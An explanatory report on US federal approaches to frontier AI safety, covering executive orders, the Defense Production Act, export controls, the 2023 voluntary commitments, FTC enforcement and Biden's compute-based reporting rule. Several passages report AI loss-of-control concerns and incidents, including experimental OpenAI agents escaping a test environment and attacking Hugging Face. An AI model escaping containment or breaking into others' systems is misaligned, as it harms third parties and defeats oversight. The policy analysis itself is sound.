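# US federal rules for frontier AI safety under Biden and Trump: executive orders, voluntary commitments and what they required of developers

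## What a president can require of AI developers without a new law

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies with American business, counts more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures but finds no comprehensive federal statute. Federal policy has instead come from the White House and its agencies. Since July 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used executive orders, company promises, testing agreements, purchasing terms and export controls to influence how developers test, secure and release their strongest models. How much a president can demand through these tools depends on statutes that mostly predate modern AI.

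### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. That level rises, so a model that led the field in 2023 no longer counts. Each model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The developer sets them by running huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which officials write as a power of ten such as 10^26. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, and a developer that has published them cannot take them back.

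Developers learn much of what a frontier model can do by testing it after training, because they don't program its abilities one by one. This testing includes red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or do harm. Some of the abilities they find are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Officials also worry that a model could guide someone with little training through biology or chemistry work that used to require an expert, including making a weapon. Loss of control is a separate worry, in which the problem starts with the model rather than its user. The model might conceal what it is doing, or enter computer systems that its developer never meant it to access.

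*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, covers both catastrophic misuse by rogue actors and "misaligned" systems, whose behavior departs from what people intended. Biden's 2023 order also covered both risks. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is narrower. It concerns models whose cyber capabilities, such as automated hacking, pass a classified threshold, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump. The shift is probably due in part to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised alarm about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* links the June order to the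 debate over that model.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue one, but the power is widely accepted. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer for Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. The president runs the executive branch, and so can tell the commerce secretary to test a model or draft a rule. AI companies are outside the executive branch, so the president normally needs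 an existing statute that allows him to impose a duty on them.

The leading case on presidential power dates from 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to order the seizure of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. Courts still use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

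Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows how little an order can require of companies directly. Trump invokes "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no statute that would let him command developers. The order assigns every task to federal officials. Developers "would be able to" offer the government early access to their models, and the order disclaims any mandatory license. Biden's 2023 order went further because it based its reporting requirement on a statute, the Defense Production Act.

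Mark and Scher conclude that a president would need new legislation to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political weight.

### The powers that recur

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct industry for national defense, which the statute defines broadly to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, describes the DPA's three working parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them first. Title III funds new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII matters most for AI because it lets the government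 obtain information from "any person" as needed to enforce or administer the Act. Refusal carries a fine of at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but willful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison. The government must usually keep the information confidential. None of the three titles creates a system for approving products before release.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Because the law requires a foreign interest, it applies much more easily to an American cloud company that rents chips to a developer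 overseas than to an American developer that releases a model to customers at home. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

Export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. The act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decide which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular item now needs a license. Criminal penalties run to $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation, and BIS can bar an offender from exporting at all. The First Amendment may limit how far such licensing can go. Mark and Scher cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s objected to needing a license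 under an older arms-export law to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his software was a form of speech, but the case ended before the Supreme Court could rule. Mark and Scher think the Constitution likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The president can set conditions for companies that sell to the federal government. A 1949 statute lets him set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and agencies write the resulting conditions into their contracts. These conditions bind only companies that want the business. A seller that breaks them can lose the contract, and in serious cases the government can exclude it from future ones. Courts have also limited this power. In 2022 and 2023, several federal appeals courts refused to let Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, because they thought the 1949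 statute did not authorize it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A developer that advertises safety tests it never ran could therefore face an FTC case, but the FTC's power over deception does not require developers to make any public claims. A first case often ends in an order that binds the company for years, with fines if the company later violates it.

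### Rules, orders, letters and promises

The same power can be used to impose duties on a company in several forms, and the form determines how long a duty is likely to last. A full agency rule takes the longest to make. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, often more than a year after it began. A valid final rule binds everyone it covers, and repealing it normally means repeating these steps and giving reasons that will survive in court. A proposal binds nobody, and a new administration can drop it with little formality. Mark and Scher count the slowness of rulemaking among the largest obstacles to regulating AI releases, since the models change faster than agencies can write rules. Congress exempted export controls from most of this process.

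An executive order does not have to go through the rulemaking procedure that agencies follow. The White House budget office and the Justice Department usually review drafts, but Richards points out that presidents have issued important orders without those steps and without legal consequence. Anyone who wants to challenge an order generally has to sue the officials carrying it out, because the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions. A new president can undo an order just as quickly, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

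A letter to one company can take effect on the day it arrives, and the public may never see it. Its force comes entirely from the statute behind it. Violating an export-control letter can bring a prison term, while ignoring a letter that asks for cooperation carries no such penalty, even if both come from the same department. The agency can withdraw either letter at will. Slaughter and May reports that Anthropic cut off all users from two models on June 12, 2026 in response to an export-control directive, and that the government mostly lifted the restrictions by the end of the month.

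Voluntary commitments are formally the weakest kind of requirement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses such a deadline breaks no law unless it has misled its customers or put the same promise into a contract.

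Most of the DPA's powers are temporary and will soon expire unless Congress renews them again. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, but let them lapse as recently as October and November 2025. The latest expiry date was September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for a stopgap spending bill, moved it to December 11. Funding under the stopgap that Trump signed on September 2 ends the same day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The administration was still turning to the Act in October, to raise fuel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). A House bill would extend the powers to 2031, raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000, and confine Title I to declared emergencies. The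 bill left committee in April on a vote of 41 to 0, but by August the Senate had no companion bill.

### Seven questions for any instrument

A developer can learn only part of what it needs to know about a measure from whether officials call it voluntary or binding. It can learn more by asking seven questions.

1. Who is addressed? It may be an agency, a whole class of developers, one named company or only those that sell to the government.
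2. What triggers it? Candidates include an amount of training compute, a score on a hacking test, a foreign customer and a signature.
3. What must the developer do? Filing a report costs far less than holding back a finished model.
4. On what authority? In October 2026 a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The legal weight of a warning like that depends on the statute that officials could use to back it up.
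5. With what penalty? Fines are the easy part to look up. A company may also comply because it fears for its contracts or its export licenses, and The Decoder doubted for this reason how willing cooperation under the June 2026 order would be.
6. Are its terms public? The government did not publish the review framework that grew out of that order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress needs to see it before writing a law of its own.
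7. How can it end? A court may strike it down, a successor may revoke it, its statute may expire, or a company may just stop.

### The instruments by date

| Date | Instrument | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments to the Biden White House; eight more follow in September | Promise |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order |
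| August 29, 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models | Agreement |
| September 11, 2024 | BIS proposes regular reporting by developers of the largest models | Proposed rule |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes export controls on advanced chips and some model weights | Agency rule |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14148 revokes Order 14110 | Executive order |
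| January 23, 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to AI leadership | Executive order |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the January export rule | Announcement |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Reorganization |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan, with an order on the AI models that agencies buy | Plan and executive order |
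| December 11, 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Executive order |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Purchasing decision |
| March 2026 | National Policy Framework for AI | Recommendations to Congress |
| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing by CAISI | Agreement |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump's Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Executive order |
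| June 5, 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on military and intelligence use of AI | Memorandum |
| June 12, 2026 | Export-control directive to Anthropic on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Directive to one company |
| August 1, 2026 | Deadline for the voluntary review framework under Order 14409 | Framework |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the order on terminology | Promise and executive order |
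| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Task force |
| December 3, 2026 | The Accord's signatories set dates for auditors, internal controls and board reviews | Promise |

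## The voluntary commitments companies made to the Biden White House in 2023

On July 21, 2023, Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House to announce that they had agreed to a set of safety commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more signed on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

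The administration presented the commitments as a stopgap. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action" and confirmed that an executive order was coming. Biden issued the order, which included a reporting rule for the largest models, seven weeks later.

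The sixteen companies all made nearly the same eight promises, though their businesses were very different. OpenAI and Anthropic trained some of the strongest models in the world, Nvidia mostly designed chips, and Salesforce sold software for managing customer relationships.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the wording of the July commitments. Each commitment has a short heading and a paragraph of detail, which includes most of what an outsider could check.

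The companies' first commitment was to red-team, or test, every major new model they released to the public, with independent experts doing part of the work. They promised to give "significant attention" to five areas: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; what the model can do when it controls tools or physical equipment; whether the model can copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. They did not promise a minimum amount of testing or name any result that would stop a release, so a developer could find that its model gives useful help to a weapons maker and release it without breaking this commitment. Officials said publicly in September that the testing would come before release, but the commitment itself has no deadline.

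The wording on information sharing is much softer. Companies would "work toward" telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The one definite duty is to set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. A company could meet this duty by joining an industry group and contributing very little, because the commitment describes sharing information about new threats only as something the forum "can" make easier.

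The third commitment, on protecting model weights, is more concrete. Companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to employees whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a secure environment, and run a program to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. That program has to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security overall could meet the standard with a weak program. Companies could still publish their weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days before the announcement.

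Companies also agreed to reward outsiders who find weaknesses in their systems. They could offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI to their existing bug bounty programs, which pay people who report security flaws. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has done this, since such a program has to be public to work. But the companies set no minimum reward and no deadline for fixing reported problems, and they did not promise not to sue researchers who probe their systems.

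The fifth commitment covers audio and visual content made with AI, but not text. Companies would develop watermarks or other records of origin that identify the service or model but not the user, along with tools for checking whether a particular image or recording came from their systems. The commitment excludes content that people can readily tell from reality, or that a company designs to be recognizable as AI, such as an assistant's default voice. The duty to mark content applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermark. Because the commitment sets no deadline for the watermark, a slow developer could go a long time without marking anything.

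The sixth commitment, public reporting, comes closest to an ordinary regulatory duty. For each significant new public release, companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Each company decides which of its releases are significant. It can also withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. This is sensible for weapons research, but it is hard for anyone outside the company to check. This commitment also has no deadline, so a report could appear months after the model.

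The seventh commitment, on societal risks, seems hard to break. Companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. A company could arguably meet the privacy part by employing a single privacy researcher.

The last commitment is to support frontier systems that help with problems like climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats. Companies also agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand AI. The commitment does not limit how companies develop or release models, and they would have commercial reasons to do much of this work anyway.

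Some of the eight commitments call for outside scrutiny of commercial systems. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the companies did not explain who would audit the technology or hold them to account.

### Which models the promises covered, and for how long

The companies that signed in July applied their model-specific commitments only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Their examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. These commitments therefore did not cover the leading products in use that summer.

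It is unclear whether the "current" frontier means the frontier as of July 2023 or one that moves as new models are released. If it is fixed at July 2023, the commitments clearly cover all the leading developers' flagship models of recent years. If it moves, they cover only a model more powerful than any other on the market, and a company in second place could release a strong new model without red-teaming it and still keep its commitments.

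The companies that signed in September used a different measure. Their promises cover models more powerful than the company's own best one (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). This suits a company whose next model may never approach GPT-4. Under either measure, a company could leave out a smaller model that was weaker overall but unusually good at, for example, virology.

The September wording is also looser. Companies would test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would red-team and share information only in ways consistent with their contractual obligations. A company that had promised a customer confidentiality could cite that promise as a reason not to disclose a problem. The September version also adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, but does not specify those responsibilities.

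Both versions tie red-teaming and reporting to public releases, so they don't call for a report on a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. This mattered less in 2023, when the main worry was what customers might do with a chatbot, than in 2026, when developers' own experimental agents were breaking into other organizations' computers.

The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House expected such rules, and described the promises in July as only a first step toward binding obligations. The law firm DWT was more cautious about the timing. In DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), its lawyers warned that binding requirements would take time, and suggested that the commitments could provide "some measure of accountability"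 until then. Congress has still not passed any such requirements, and the commitments do not specify whether a state or foreign law would be enough to end them. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not undo them either, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of the commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the White House text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a program for detecting insider threats. They then tried to answer each question for each of the 16 companies, for a total of 480 decisions. They accepted only material that the companies had released by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For questions about a particular model, they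 looked at the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. Wording that close readers interpret differently would be harder to enforce, because a company could easily argue that it did what it promised.

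The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The table shows how the companies did on each commitment.

| Commitment | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 92% |
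| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. The paper's text lists Palantir among the zeros, but its results table gives the company a perfect score. Counting Palantir's points would raise the average to 23 percent, still the lowest of the eight commitments.

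The 92 percent score for watermarking is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models pass automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Many of these companies were following an existing industry standard for labeling content.

All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models directly. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered all the dangers on the White House list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

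The seven July signers averaged 69 percent and the eight September signers 45 percent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish documents, so Wang and colleagues think the July group's extra time is a less likely explanation than a better fit between the commitments and those companies' business practices. If the better fit explains the gap, a high score may partly reflect what a company was already doing or would have done without the White House, and the scoring cannot separate that from changes the commitments brought about.

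Public documents also cannot show whether a company kept its word. A zero could mean that Meta had no insider-threat program, or that it had one and did not disclose it. Apart from the material in their public reports, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they were doing, and there are good reasons not to reveal how model weights are protected. A company could also get a point for a practice that it described well but carried out badly. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organization, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

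On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven July signers about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information. But companies grade themselves generously. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, and Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty program without specifying that it covered AI. Wang and colleagues would rather have each company publish a report six months after signing, describing what it did for each commitment and what it changed as a result.

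### From the White House to Seoul

The 2023 commitments did not specify when a model was too dangerous to release. Some of the companies began to answer this question themselves in documents now called frontier safety frameworks, which Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a typical framework, the company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them.

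Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, co-chaired by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven of the July 2023 companies and foreign developers such as France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The Seoul text drew on existing frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

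*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold, and promised to publish frameworks explaining all this.

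The Seoul commitments go much further than the White House text, which mainly commits companies to testing and reporting. The companies accepted in Seoul that some test results should stop a model's release or even its development. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that sets them very high can keep the promise without ever holding back a model.

By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI (2025), examines the other 12 frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria to judge how well each company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and governs the whole process. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers say may be natural for a field with far less experience of managing risk than aviation or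 nuclear power. They are more worried by commitments so vague that a reader can't predict what a company would decide, or tell afterward whether it kept its word.

Stelling and colleagues graded the written frameworks, while Wang and colleagues had graded evidence of what companies did. A developer could therefore score well with SaferAI by writing an excellent framework and then not follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for giving outside reviewers access to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, which is often unclear. When it came out, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews. The September 2026 White House accord with six companies also relies on outside auditors.

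Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds companies' frameworks into reporting requirements. Laws that do this also take on the frameworks' vagueness. A company that began by describing its own policy in its own words may end up legally required to publish it and report on it.

### Whether anyone could enforce the promises

The White House attached no penalty to the 2023 commitments. But four days after the July announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye published a post, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), arguing that the FTC could enforce them.

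The argument begins with the public nature of the companies' promises. Senior executives publicly agreed to a published list at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI then repeated or expanded on the commitments on their own websites. The FTC's power over deception covers promises to consumers wherever a company makes them, whether in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech.

The FTC has also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary sets of rules for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Vague wording would not necessarily protect a developer, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a claim leaves on an ordinary consumer. The post concludes that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the commitments.

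On privacy, the FTC has similarly warned that companies that sell access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

Safety promises are harder to enforce than this suggests. Kelley Drye concedes in its post that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies leeway, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. When a case settles, the agency doesn't have to defend its legal theory before a judge. The data-transfer cases were also simpler, because a company claiming to be in Safe Harbor either had a current certification or did not, whereas no one certifies that a developer has done enough red-teaming. A developer could also argue that its promise didn't cover the model in question.

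The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, invoked the FTC's deception test against a July 2026 proposal to classify steering a chatbot's answers toward undisclosed goals as deceptive. Applied to a broken safety promise, the same test requires showing that the promise mattered to consumers' choices. That seems plausible for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children. It is much less plausible for a promise to guard model weights against insiders, because few customers have heard of such promises, even though a theft could harm far more people.

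No FTC case over the 2023 commitments has become public. The agency opened an inquiry into OpenAI that year, but its questions, sent in a 20-page letter, were about how the company handled personal data and developed its models, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC's later AI cases have included ordinary false advertising. In April 2025, for instance, Workado settled allegations that it had made misleading claims about how well its AI product worked, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*.

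The theory may get a better test from an FTC investigation into whether AI companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation became public on September 30, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems. On October 14 the FTC sent both companies information demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which it would need to compare the companies' public statements with their conduct. The demands can cover the internal records that Wang and colleagues could not see. The FTC later required testimony from Anthropic executives, but by early November it had announced no formal action against either company.

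State attorneys general have moved faster, using consumer-protection laws that closely resemble the FTC's. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had hidden serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. Eight more states sued on October 14. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and some want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users.

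California's suit of November 16 comes closest to Kelley Drye's argument, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public about how it tests models. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were getting out.

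California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If California wins, developers will have to describe their safety work more carefully. The 2023 commitments would probably not help the state much, because the promises to red-team and report apply to public releases and these agents were running inside OpenAI's own research systems.

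## Biden's 2023 executive order and its reporting rule for the largest models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it assigns work to federal agencies, on subjects including civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. But Section 4.2 put legal duties on the companies building the largest models, which had promised in July to test their models and publish some of the results. It required the commerce secretary to make them report to the government.

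The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the order's text and a letter from Biden to the Speaker of the House. Biden had to notify Congress because section 4.2 uses emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to track foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order imposes its duties on American developers under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

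### Who had to report

The order is concerned with "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that are trained on broad data, generally by predicting parts of that data without human labels, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

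A model meets this definition even if it has safeguards. For example, a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent counts even if its developer has trained it to refuse. This makes sense because users often find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the weights can remove them.

The part about dangerous tasks is hard to apply to a finished model and impossible to apply to one that doesn't exist yet. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to define technical conditions for reporting, and set temporary ones that developers could apply by counting operations, without judging whether a model was dangerous. The temporary conditions covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins.

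The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, so it began before training. It also covered models that a developer meant to keep for its own researchers, whereas the voluntary commitments on testing and reporting had applied only to public releases.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government, whether or not they trained any models. Under the temporary definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, were connected directly or through one another by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

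### What developers had to report

Developers had to describe any current or planned work on training a dual-use foundation model, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. Outside researchers later found less public evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises on weight security than on any other subject. A confidential report to the government would have removed the main excuse for disclosing so little, since a company could describe its defenses without publishing them.

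The order also required companies to report the results of red-teaming and the steps they had taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list closely follows the one in the July commitments but leaves out societal harms such as bias.

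Before the guidance existed, developers had to report results only from red-teaming they had conducted. A company that hadn't tested its model for help with biological weapons would have had no results to report. Neither section 4.2 nor the July commitments specified a test result that would stop a release.

### How much computing the thresholds represent

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

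training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations. This is about 10^26, the order's reporting threshold.

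In effect, the order required companies to report the location of any computing cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, but chips rarely reach their theoretical speed in training because they sit idle while data moves to and between them. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

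A computing cluster that met the order's reporting threshold would have been huge in 2023. It would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip that year, each performing about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision then common in training. With the H100's predecessor, the A100, it would have needed about 320,000. But the order didn't specify a precision, and an H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, so 50,000 would have been enough. Training a model to the order's separate threshold for models would take about 70 million H100 hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour.

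No publicly known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25. The first public model over the threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, which outside estimates put at 4 × 10^26 or more. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, and xAI's Grok 4 probably passed it as well. The reporting rule would have given the government a complete list of such models, which nobody outside the companies can compile because leading developers now seldom publish the numbers needed for the formula.

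Biology models passed their reporting threshold sooner than general models did. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported using about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024. That is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The reporting duties had a gap, because a foreign developer could train a model on chips rented from an American cloud company without owning a cluster or having an office in the United States. A separate Biden plan would have required the cloud companies to report on their customers.

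The plan built on an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Like Trump, Biden relied on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. That emergency met the International Emergency Economic Powers Act's requirement of a foreign threat.

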